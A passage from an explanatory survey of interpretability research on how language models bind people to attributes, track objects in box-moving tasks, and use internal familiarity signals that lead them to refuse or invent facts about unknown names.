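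Before any change, the model gave the original answers at least 99% of the time. Exchanging the countries' tags reduced this rate to between 0% and 3%, and exchanging the people's tags reduced it to at most 1%. Exchanging both restored it to at least 97%. If the exchanges merely damaged the hidden states, making both should not restore the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

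The tags also worked across tasks. With three people and three countries, tags taken from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for tags from the original task and 33% for guessing. Tags from short biographies, where each attribute is several tokens long, gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound attributes differently, so binding IDs are common but not universal.

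### Looking back in two steps

A tag has to distinguish one pair from another, and later work suggests that it does so by recording the order in which the pairs appear. In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced this kind of retrieval to a small set of attention heads that track an entity's position. For lists of seven items, though, position only loosely predicted the model's behaviour.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers in two steps:

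1. It uses "Carla" and "cup" to find out which drink it needs, which is the second one.
2. It uses "second" to find the drink itself, which is coffee.

They call each step a *lookback*. While the model processes the story, it stores an address at the token "coffee", along with information it may need later. When it processes the question, it forms a matching pointer at the final token. Attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the information to the final token. In the passage about cities, the model would first use "Bob" to find "second", then use "second" to find Thailand.

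To test this, Prakash and colleagues took the final token's hidden state from another story, in which Carla comes first and has tea, and copied it into the original run. The model should then output "tea" if that state already contained the answer, or "beer", the first drink in the original story, if it contained only "first". When they copied the state at any layer from 34 to 52, the model output "beer", which is the wrong answer for both stories. After layer 56, it output "tea". The model therefore seems to represent the drink's place in the order before it retrieves the drink.

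This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that exchanging positions hardly mattered, because they exchanged the positions after the model had already processed the passage and assigned its tags. A tag can still record that France came first after "France" moves.

Prakash and colleagues used stories with two characters and analysed 80 for which the model answered correctly. Two characters are easy to tell apart by order, so we can't tell from their results whether the same method works for twenty.

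### Position, name and pointer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 pairs or triples. They found that position alone could not explain the answers and that models combine three ways of finding an attribute, such as "tea" when asked "What does Tim love?" after a list that ends with "Tim loves tea".

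- Retrieval by position finds the food in the fourth pair, because Tim is fourth.
- Retrieval by name, which they call *lexical*, finds the food bound to "Tim".
- Retrieval by pointer, which they call *reflexive*, follows a direct pointer to the token "tea".

In ordinary text all three lead to tea. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the final token's hidden state from one passage into another:

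- **Original:** "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- **Source of the patch:** "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

In the second passage, the question names Ann, Ann is in the second pair, and the right answer is pie. Each of these three facts leads to a different food in the original passage.

| What the model uses from the patched state | Answer in the original passage |
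|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | Jam |
| Name: "Ann" | Ale |
| Pointer: the token "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing | Tea |

When the patched state pointed to the first or last place in a list of 20, the model's answer almost always followed position. In the middle of the list, position determined only about 20% of the answers. Name and pointer accounted for many of the rest, and when none of the three predicted the answer, it usually came from a place near the one indicated by position. The model seems to represent the middle of a list as a rough region. Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed this with a probe, which identified the first and last places easily from hidden states but confused those in between.

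The model needs a pointer because it processes each word using only the text up to that point. In "Ann loves pie", it reaches "Ann" before "pie", so it can't yet label Ann as the person who loves pie. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model instead stores a pointer to "Ann" at "pie" and retrieves it when asked "Who loves pie?" Their results fit this proposal: models relied mostly on the pointer when the answer came first in its clause and mostly on the name when the answer came last. The pointer may also help explain why a model can reverse a fact stated in the prompt. Learning a fact in training adds no such pointer from the description back to the name.

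The experiment could not show whether the patched state contained a pointer to "pie" or the answer itself, since either could make the model answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second passage so that its answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the original. If the state contained the answer itself, the patched model should have answered "cod". It did not, although it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier state must therefore have contained a pointer, which had nothing to refer to in a passage without "cod".

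### Predicting the answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each place $i$ in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the places that position, name and pointer indicate. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$ whose width $\sigma$ is greatest in the middle of the list. Each bracket equals 1 if $i$ is the place indicated and 0 otherwise, so name and pointer each raise the score of a single place. The weights for name and pointer also vary with the place. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

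They fitted the formula to patching results from Gemma-2 2B on lists of 20 and tested it on held-out combinations of places. They measured the match between predicted and actual probabilities with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap.

| Prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but position indicates exactly one place | 0.85 |
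| Position as a bell curve, without name or pointer | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Name and pointer, without position | 0.67 to 0.68 |
| Equal probability for every place | about 0.50 |
| Position only, indicating exactly one place | 0.44 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues stress the gap between their formula's score of 0.95 and the 0.44 for the earlier view that models retrieve attributes purely by position. But the 0.44 version assumes that the model never picks a neighbouring place. Allowing for imprecise position with a bell curve raises the score to between 0.69 and 0.84, which is much of the improvement. Name and pointer add the rest. The 0.95 also measures the fit to averages over 150 patched runs for each combination of places, so the formula might not predict the answers to individual questions.

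The same three mechanisms appeared when Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the wording, for example by replacing "is stored in box B" with "ended up in box B". They also inserted filler sentences between the pairs. The pattern held at first, but when the filler reached about 10,000 tokens, retrieval by name weakened and position became almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first pair. They suggest this may be why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

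### When "she" or "the doctor" replaces the name

In these experiments the question repeats a word from the passage exactly, which makes retrieval by name easy. Suppose instead a passage introduces Alice as a doctor and Bob as a lawyer, and continues with "The doctor has a brother in Rome." To answer where Alice's brother is, the model has to give the brother Alice's tag in a sentence that doesn't name her.

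Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a method that can partly check whether a model keeps people and their attributes together. It extracts the statements WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the model's hidden states for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Probes first identify the people and jobs. The method then pairs them by comparing their hidden states in a *binding subspace*, a small set of directions in which "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist".

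Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple fixed sentences, but the probes still worked on passages rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. The tags therefore don't depend on one sentence pattern or one language. However, the method only covers a fixed list of people and properties, and a translation usually keeps the name "Greg". The result shows that binding survives a change in the surrounding words, which is easier than surviving a change in how the text refers to Greg.

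*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) comes closer to testing a changed description. It uses passages in which each person has several attributes, such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" followed by "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin". In the middle layers of Llama-3 8B and Qwen3-8B, the hidden states at the four cities form a grid, with one direction corresponding to the person and the other to the relation. "Phoenix" and "Austin" line up as birthplaces even though the wording differs. Moving the state at "Berlin" away from its place in the grid made the model less likely to give Berlin as the answer, while moving it in random directions had little effect.

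Dai and colleagues also tried their method on passages that describe people a second time without repeating the first description. In one example, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada. The passage then says that "the person living in Singapore" is male and "the person living in Canada" is female. From the hidden state at "female", their probe identified the right person 94% of the time when the passage contradicted gender stereotypes and 95% of the time when it matched them. The model had evidently connected the new description to the person introduced earlier, or at least to that person's place in the order. In this example the CEO comes second both times, so a probe that only detected "second" would also succeed. Passages that reverse the order in the second description would distinguish the two explanations.

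Pronouns raise a similar problem. Some of Dai and colleagues' passages name Bob and then continue with "he", and the attributes that follow still have distinct places in the grid. But Bob is the last person named, so the model could link "he" to him by choosing the most recent name. That rule would pick the wrong person in "Alice met Bob after she moved to Rome". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) examines a related task, in which a model has to keep using the right pronoun for one person after sentences about other people. In that task the pronoun is an attribute to remember, while in the sentence about Rome it is the model's only clue that Alice is the one who moved.

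### Which attributes models swap

The three mechanisms imply that when models swap attributes, they will mostly do so between neighbours in the middle of a long list. Suppose a question is about the tenth of 20 people, and position gives the ninth, tenth and eleventh scores of 1.6, 2.0 and 1.6. If these three people were the only candidates, a softmax would give the tenth person's attribute a probability of 43% and each neighbour's 29%. If retrieval by name then added 3 to the tenth score, the probability of the right answer would rise to 94%. Swaps should therefore be rare when the name provides a strong signal. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with the name or the pointer, Gemma-2 2B consistently answered correctly.

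A changed description could weaken that signal. If the list uses "Alice" and the question uses "the doctor", the model may have less to match directly and may depend more on position. Swaps between neighbours should then be more common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test this, but they patched in names that were absent from the list. The model then relied on position instead, and its answers scattered around the correct position.

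These errors differ from false attributes that a model draws from stored knowledge, because the swapped attribute is in the text. The correct attribute is often still readable in the hidden states. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested 16 open models on lists of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. In the 14 models that made enough errors to analyse, a probe at the final token identified the right word in about 32% of errors, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. So in a substantial minority of errors, the hidden states contained the right pairing but the model gave another answer.

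Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's whenever the two differed. With lists of six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by 17 percentage points on average. It also made between 3% and 36% of the previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

Long gaps between a pair and the question cause another kind of swap, in which the model gives a more recent value. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found that when models chose the wrong candidate over long distances, recency was often the reason. For such errors in Qwen2.5-3B, a probe recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. At one long distance, repeating the correct pair near the question raised the number of right answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. This fits the finding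 that position is most reliable at the end of a text.

Models can swap people's attributes even in very short passages. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) used the prompt "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." The correct answer to what Bob prepares is "drinks". Alice prepares the food and Bob consumes it, so the token "food" would need two tags, one for each person, and a record of which verb goes with each. Open models scored close to chance, and larger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 also struggled.

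Bogdan and Lindsey's probes on Qwen3-32B suggest a reason. In lists of characters, the hidden states for each character also contain the previous character's traits, in largely separate directions. The model uses this second set of traits to answer who came after Alice, but not to answer who is tall. So it can represent two people at one token without being able to look up both there. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the food question correctly, which Bogdan and Lindsey take as a sign that newer models may bind attributes in more sophisticated ways.

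## Objects that move: tracking changes of state

In those experiments, everything a passage says about a person stays true to the end, but most stories report changes. A reader who learns that Prince has given away his guitar has to stop counting it among his possessions while still treating it as the same guitar. Researchers use the term *entity tracking* for keeping an entity's current state correct as a text reports changes.

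### Seven boxes

Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced a widely used test in 2023. Seven boxes hold everyday objects, and short sentences put objects in, take them out or move them. A typical problem looks like this:

> The coin is in Box 0, the guitar is in Box 1, the lamp and the cup are in Box 2, the shoe is in Box 3, the map is in Box 4, the key is in Box 5, the ring is in Box 6. Put the letter into Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 2. Move the coin in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

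The correct continuation lists the guitar, the letter and the coin. A question about Box 4 would be much easier, because no later sentence affects that box and the model can copy the answer from the opening. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) therefore grouped their results by how many operations affected each box. Models trained on computer code did better.

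Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside three open models to find out how they solve such problems. They also reworded the openings to put the object first. The original form, "Box 1 contains the guitar", sometimes let a model answer by repeating whatever had followed the same words earlier.

None of the three models is recent, and they differ widely in ability. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact contents of a box 91% of the time after one operation on it and 57% after seven. CodeLlama-13B, the main subject of the study, did so 13% of the time after one operation, with no examples in the prompt and empty boxes left out. But the first object it named was right 91% of the time in passages with one Put sentence and 84% in passages with one Remove sentence. Most of the experiments use problems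 where the first object was right, so they explain more about that first choice than about complete answers.

### No running record

A person could solve the problem by writing down the contents of every box and updating the list after each sentence. A model might do the same in its hidden states, or it might collect the relevant objects from the earlier sentences only when the question names Box 1.

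Tang and colleagues trained probes for both possibilities on the hidden state at the final "the". To look for a full list, they trained one probe for each of the 100 objects in the dataset to predict which of the seven boxes held that object, if any. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes were right less than 30% of the time on objects mentioned in the passage, compared with about 12% by chance. Simpler probes, which only predicted whether an object was in the box named in the question, reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% by chance. A third set easily detected which objects the passage mentioned. The final state therefore contains information about the objects in the passage, but separates them only by whether they belong in that box.

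The 90% makes the result look stronger than it is. The example mentions nine objects, so for a box with one object in it, a probe that always answered "no" would be right 8 times out of 9, or 89%. Tang and colleagues report that the simpler probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and that 57% of the objects they placed there belonged there. Two tokens earlier, at the box number in the question, these figures were only 36% and 9%. At the box numbers in the operation sentences, where a record should appear if the model updates it sentence by sentence, they were 29% and 13%. So the model seems to gather the contents of the box at the very end. Linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so their failure to find a running record is weaker evidence than their success in finding the contents at the end. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

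Tang and colleagues conclude that CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B process all the changes in parallel. If the models instead applied the changes one at a time over their layers at the final token, they would first represent Box 1 as holding the guitar, then the guitar and the letter, and finally all three objects. Probes for the earlier contents should then work best in earlier layers, but Tang and colleagues found no such order in either model.

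### Adding an object

To see how a model tracks an object being added to a box, Tang and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with their outputs on a passage about different objects. The heads that mattered most in CodeLlama-13B work in sequence. Given the instruction "Put the letter into Box 1", early heads link the letter to the box number. When the question names Box 1, heads in the middle layers attend to the number in that instruction and pass on the letter's place in the order, much as models do with people and their countries. Late heads use this place to retrieve the word "letter".

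The model finds the guitar, which was in the box from the start, in nearly the same way. The two chains use largely different heads to link objects to boxes, but those heads do the same job, since Tang and colleagues could swap one set for the other with little loss. Both chains also encode an object's place along the same directions in the hidden state. A Put sentence therefore works like another line of the opening description.

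When a box held both original and added objects, CodeLlama-13B usually named only the original ones or only the added ones. It gave the complete contents 19% of the time. Having two separate lookups and no combined record may explain this error.

### A removal tag that ignores the box

After "Remove the cup from Box 2", the model has to make "cup" a less likely answer. Tang and colleagues compared the removed object's score with its score in the same passage without the Remove sentence. Unexpectedly, the sentence raised the scores of most objects, perhaps because it makes clearer what kind of word should come next. The removed object's score rose much less, so the object dropped in the ranking. It also dropped, but less far, when the question was about a different box.

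This suggests that the model marks the cup as removed without taking account of the box. To find the mark, Tang and colleagues trained probes to tell whether an object had never been in a box, was in it, or had been removed from it. They could read this information both at the object ("cup") and at the box number ("2"). They then erased it by removing the part of the hidden state that the probes relied on. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, this means replacing the hidden state $h$ with

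$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w,$$

which leaves nothing along $w$ and does not change the rest. When they erased the tag at "cup" in early layers, the model listed the cup among the contents of Box 2 again. Erasing it at "2" had no such effect. The model thus contains a tag for the cup's removal from Box 2 in particular, but what it uses is a tag on the cup alone.

This does no harm in the original task because no two objects in a passage have the same name, so an object removed from its box is gone from every box. The more precise tag at the box number also becomes harder to read as the passage goes on, while the tag on the object stays about as clear. A Move sentence combines both operations by putting a removal tag on the object and linking it to its new box.

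The drop in ranking for objects removed from other boxes appeared in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models that Tang and colleagues tested, including some with no special training on code. They ran the erasure experiment only on CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, with similar results. They could not find the components that read the tag and suppress the object.

### Two pills and a returned peach

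If the removal tag is attached to a word regardless of the box, a model should fail in situations that the original task never includes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 problems for each of three such situations. A model fails when it leaves out the object that should still be in the box. When a model failed, they erased the removal tag. The table gives the share of failures that this repaired at the best layer.

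| Situation | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B: failed | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text removes "the hat" from Box 0 | Box 3 still holds the hat | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 still holds a pill | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | Box 0 holds the peach | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

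The problem with the two pills is the clearest test of identity. The text states which pill is gone, and nothing has happened to the other one. A model that represented them as two objects with the same label should still include the pill in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B sometimes omits objects when nothing has been removed, so some failures may have a cause other than the tag. But in nearly three-quarters of the failures in both models, erasing the tag restored the pill to the model's answer, so the model had evidently applied the removal to everything called "pill".

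The hat problem has the highest failure rates but is harder to interpret. A reader told to take a hat out of a box that doesn't contain one might assume the writer got the box number wrong and meant the box with the hat. Leaving out the hat would then be a reasonable answer.

The returned-peach example tests whether a model recognizes that a removed object has been put back. CodeLlama-13B often treated the removal as permanent, and erasing the tag seldom helped. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to work out which sentence came later, and erasing the tag would not help with that. Llama-3.1-70B failed on about 1% of 300 problems, or roughly three, so its repair rate of 50% means little. Its success counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a tagged word is suppressed whatever follows. In the larger model, a later Put sentence must be able to override the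 tag.

The larger model's results would also fit a rule of answering from the last sentence that names the object. This rule gives the right answer for the peach, which the text last mentions as going into Box 0, and the wrong answer for the hat and the pill. It would also solve every problem in the original task, where each sentence names the object it affects. A model can therefore do well on the box task without working through the changes in sequence.

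### Changes that do not name the object

The rule fails for instructions such as "swap the contents of Box 0 and Box 1". To find the coin after 20 swaps, a reader has to know where it was before each swap, although no sentence mentions the coin. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained and fine-tuned models on such rearrangements and found that the models learned one of two methods.

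One method combines neighbouring steps. If a text describes swapping the contents of positions 1 and 2, and then those of positions 2 and 3, the items that began in positions 1, 2 and 3 end in positions 3, 1 and 2 respectively. The model can treat this as a single rearrangement and combine it with the next pair of steps in a later layer. In the other method, early layers work out whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and later layers combine steps to identify the correct one among those that remain. Models that learned the first method tended to generalise better.

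These models accumulate a sequence of changes across their layers, which Tang and colleagues did not find in CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B. They suspect that the wording of the box task explains the difference, because a model that can look up an object by name can rely less on tracking it. Training may matter too, since Li and colleagues trained their models specifically on rearrangements. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

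### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but its layers run one after another. A model with 80 layers can therefore perform only a limited number of steps that each depend on the previous one, however long the text is. Combining swaps in pairs reduces the number of sequential rounds, so 8 swaps need 3 rounds and 1,000 need about 10. But the number of rounds still grows with the text, while the number of layers is fixed. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) describes a harder box task designed to expose this weakness, with up to 32 operations and more changes per object.

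A better method might avoid the growing number of rounds. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) summarizes what is known about this by sorting changes into four kinds.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Set once | x is 4 |
| Overwritten | x is 4, and later x is 2 |
| Changed relative to itself | add 5 to x |
| Exchanged | swap x and y |

The paper proves that one idealised type of transformer can handle the first three kinds at any length. It can't do the same for exchanges among five or more items if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a conjecture in complexity theory. The conjecture is that circuits of fixed depth can't solve every problem solvable by circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input. Most specialists expect it to be true, but nobody has proved it. Under stricter assumptions about how precisely a transformer stores numbers, it can't handle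 some patterns of overwriting either.

Small models trained only on such problems mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Transformers with 275 million parameters learned to handle overwriting at the lengths they had trained on, but never fully learned exchanges, even at those lengths. Gated DeltaNet, which can keep a running record because it updates a fixed-size memory at every token, learned exchanges perfectly at those lengths, and one version still worked on sequences about ten times longer. A 7-billion-parameter model that combined this kind of memory with attention and was trained on ordinary text did no better than chance on exchanges, so the design was not enough by itself.

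### Writing the state down

The limit applies to what a model can do before it produces the next token. As with two-hop questions, a model that writes down an intermediate result, such as "Box 1 now holds the guitar and the letter", can use all its layers again for the next step. Tang and colleagues cite several earlier papers which found that written reasoning eases the limit in this way. Writing out the steps splits one long sequence of changes into many short ones, but makes the text longer.

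They also suggest that a fresh statement of the contents helps because the model doesn't have to rely on old tags at box numbers, which fade over a long passage. This is more plausible for added objects than for removed ones, since the removal tag the model actually uses is on the object and hardly fades.

Written reasoning fails when the model runs out of room for it. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for long inputs, includes a task with 100 tables, each with five cups, three of which hide balls. The model reads thousands of tokens describing swaps and then has to answer a question about a single table. One Qwen 3.5 model copied out the swaps in order and ran out of space at number 817, although on average only one swap in a hundred involves any given table. Raising the reasoning limit for open models from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes improved their scores on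 the LEAPS tests, but raising it to 32,000 improved them little further.

### Tracking in the models of 2026

Recent closed models do well on short tracking problems and much worse on long ones. Yen and colleagues standardised the scores on their six tracking tasks so that 0 is the average over all models and lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all scored between 2.0 and 2.1 standard deviations above that average. At 128,000 tokens, they dropped to 1.3, 0.8 and 0.5. At 512,000 tokens, leading models often did no better than crude guessing on tasks such as the cups, though they could still find facts stated in texts of that length almost perfectly. Yen and colleagues set the models' reasoning effort to medium and told them not to use code, which would make the cup task easy.

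Accuracy depends on the kind of change as well as the length of the input. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are newer still. All four did well when values were set once or overwritten. When values were updated relative to their previous values or swapped, accuracy fell to chance once the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The theoretical limit can't fully explain this drop, because an idealised transformer can handle values that are updated relative to their previous values. Yen and colleagues found a similar contrast in a task about piles of coins. Raising the share of swaps from 10% to 90%, with fewer coins added or removed, lowered four models' scores by as much as half on shorter inputs.

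Yen and colleagues also gave several models a list of market orders, either in the usual sequence or in reverse. A model that keeps a running record and updates it after each order should do worse on the reversed list, but the scores mostly differed by less than 3 points. This agrees with what Tang and colleagues found inside older models, although scores can also be similar because a model does badly on both versions.

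*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) compared people and models on narratives closer to ordinary stories, which seldom contain hundreds of unnamed swaps. Both became less accurate as the situations grew more complex. Some models with fewer than a billion parameters could track entities in these narratives, and large enough models were more accurate than people. The paper suggests that earlier estimates of how large a model must be to track entities may reflect the demands of particular tests.

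## Invented facts about unfamiliar and shared names

In a box problem, the prompt contains everything a model needs for a correct answer, but a question such as "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" supplies only a name. If the model has learned nothing about the person, it can decline to answer or make up a date. A made-up date is a *hallucinated attribute*, a false property that a model states as if it were known.

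A language model can attribute false facts to a person in at least two ways. It may treat an unfamiliar name as a familiar one, or it may combine facts about several people who share a name. Declining to answer would prevent the model from inventing a birthday for an unfamiliar name such as Wilson Brown. It is a poor remedy for shared names, because every fact in a merged biography may be true of someone with that name.

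### Directions for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal inside a model that distinguishes entities it can recall facts about from those it can't. They studied Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. The models completed sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. They acknowledge that the models may have guessed correctly about some of the entities counted as known.

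They then searched the hidden state at the last token of each name with *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), the kind of network behind the Obama signal in Neuronpedia's catalogue. An SAE approximates a hidden state $x$ as a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $a_j$ is a *latent*, which is zero unless it is active, and $d_j$ is the direction that the latent adds. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt hidden state, training minimises

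$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert a(x) \rVert_0,$$

where the second term counts the active latents and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. Because the SAE can use only a few latents at a time, it tends to devote each one to a pattern that recurs in many texts. People can often recognise the pattern by reading passages where the latent is active.

To find latents for familiarity, Ferrando and colleagues gave each one a score for each type of entity:

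$$s_j = (\text{share of known entities with } a_j > 0) - (\text{share of unknown entities with } a_j > 0).$$

A latent that was active for 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8 for players, the difference between the two rates. The researchers ranked the latents by their lowest score across the four entity types, so a latent that worked only for basketball players would rank low. To find latents for unknown entities, they subtracted the rate for known entities from the rate for unknown ones.

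In Gemma 2 2B, the top latent for known entities is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The top latent for unknown entities is active on "Wilson Brown" and on "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist. The scores rise through the early layers and level off around layer 9. The earlier layers could have added associations to a name by then, so the latents may partly reflect how many they found.

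The latent for unknown entities is also active on "Michael Joordan". A person would read this as a misspelling of a famous name, but the model treated it as unfamiliar because of one extra letter. Yona and colleagues' neuron for Barack Obama was less sensitive to altered spellings, though they studied a different model.

### Steering refusal and invention

A latent may track familiarity without affecting what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues therefore turned to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They added a latent's direction to the hidden state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question:

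$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j.$$

With the direction for unknown entities, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also declined to say where LeBron James was born. With the direction for known entities, it replied that Wilson Brown was a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. On average, though, the direction for known entities lowered the refusal rate only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

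These interventions are strong, because the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. Removing a direction is a gentler test. Ferrando and colleagues altered every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state so that none could write along the direction for unknown entities, similar to how Tang and colleagues erased removal tags. The model then refused far less often, which is better evidence that its ordinary refusals depend on that direction.

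The SAEs were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably linked refusal to a familiarity signal the model already had.

The same directions affect recall. In Geva and colleagues' account, attention heads in later layers extract the answer from the last token of the subject. Ferrando and colleagues found that such heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the direction for unknown entities reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the direction for known entities increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model more likely to refuse and less able to retrieve whatever it does know.

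### Refusal as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model treats an entity as unfamiliar and refuses to answer. A familiar name such as "Michael Jordan" activates signals that suppress this default, so the model answers.

The researchers tested the mechanism with a made-up name, Michael Batkin. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* recounts that Claude at first declined to answer a question about him, but began to invent an answer when the researchers injected signals of familiarity.

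The default can also fail without any intervention. If someone asks for the title of one of Andrej Karpathy's lesser-known papers, the well-known AI researcher's name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model doesn't know the title. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* points out that a model may therefore confidently give false information about famous people while refusing to answer questions about obscure ones.

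### Familiarity by degrees

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether hidden states reflect how familiar a name is. The test used 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, divided into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names of similar length. The twelve models came from four families: Bielik and PLLuM, which have been trained extensively on Polish text, and Gemma-4 and Qwen3, which are general multilingual models.

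Brzezinka trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of a question such as "Who is X?", before the model began to answer. The probe separated real names from invented ones in every model family, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 in the largest model of each. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random real name above a random invented one, so guessing would give 0.5. However, a classifier that used only the letters of the names reached 0.79, so the probe may partly detect how natural a name looks.

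Among the real names, the probe's score rose with popularity in the Polish-adapted models, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. Further training on Polish text seems to account for much of this difference, since it raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in a model based on Mistral-NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 in one based on Llama 3.1. This would be expected if familiarity mainly reflects how much text about an entity the model was trained on.

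A model that has a familiarity signal may still not use it to decline a question. Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers from the largest model in each family, including 400 about invented people and places. The Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never refused. Gemma-4-12B did, but how often depended heavily on the kind of entity. It declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for real cities. Brzezinka suggests that Gemma has a general policy of caution about biographies in addition to its familiarity signal.

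Brzezinka changed this caution by steering Gemma-4-12B with the difference between its average hidden states for known and unfamiliar athletes, added or subtracted at one layer. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for 42 well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Steering with random directions of the same length garbled the text and produced no refusals.

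The result is stronger than Ferrando and colleagues' effect with known entities, but it comes from one model and one profession. Brzezinka also computed and tested the direction on the same athletes, and applied it at every step of the answer. The experiment shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that it normally determines whether the model answers.

### When a model answers anyway

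A model can contain a signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions were unanswerable because, for example, a document was missing or no definite answer existed, not because a name was unfamiliar, so the results apply to names only by analogy.

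Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply:

$$\Delta = \max_{t \in C} z_t - \max_{t \in A} z_t.$$

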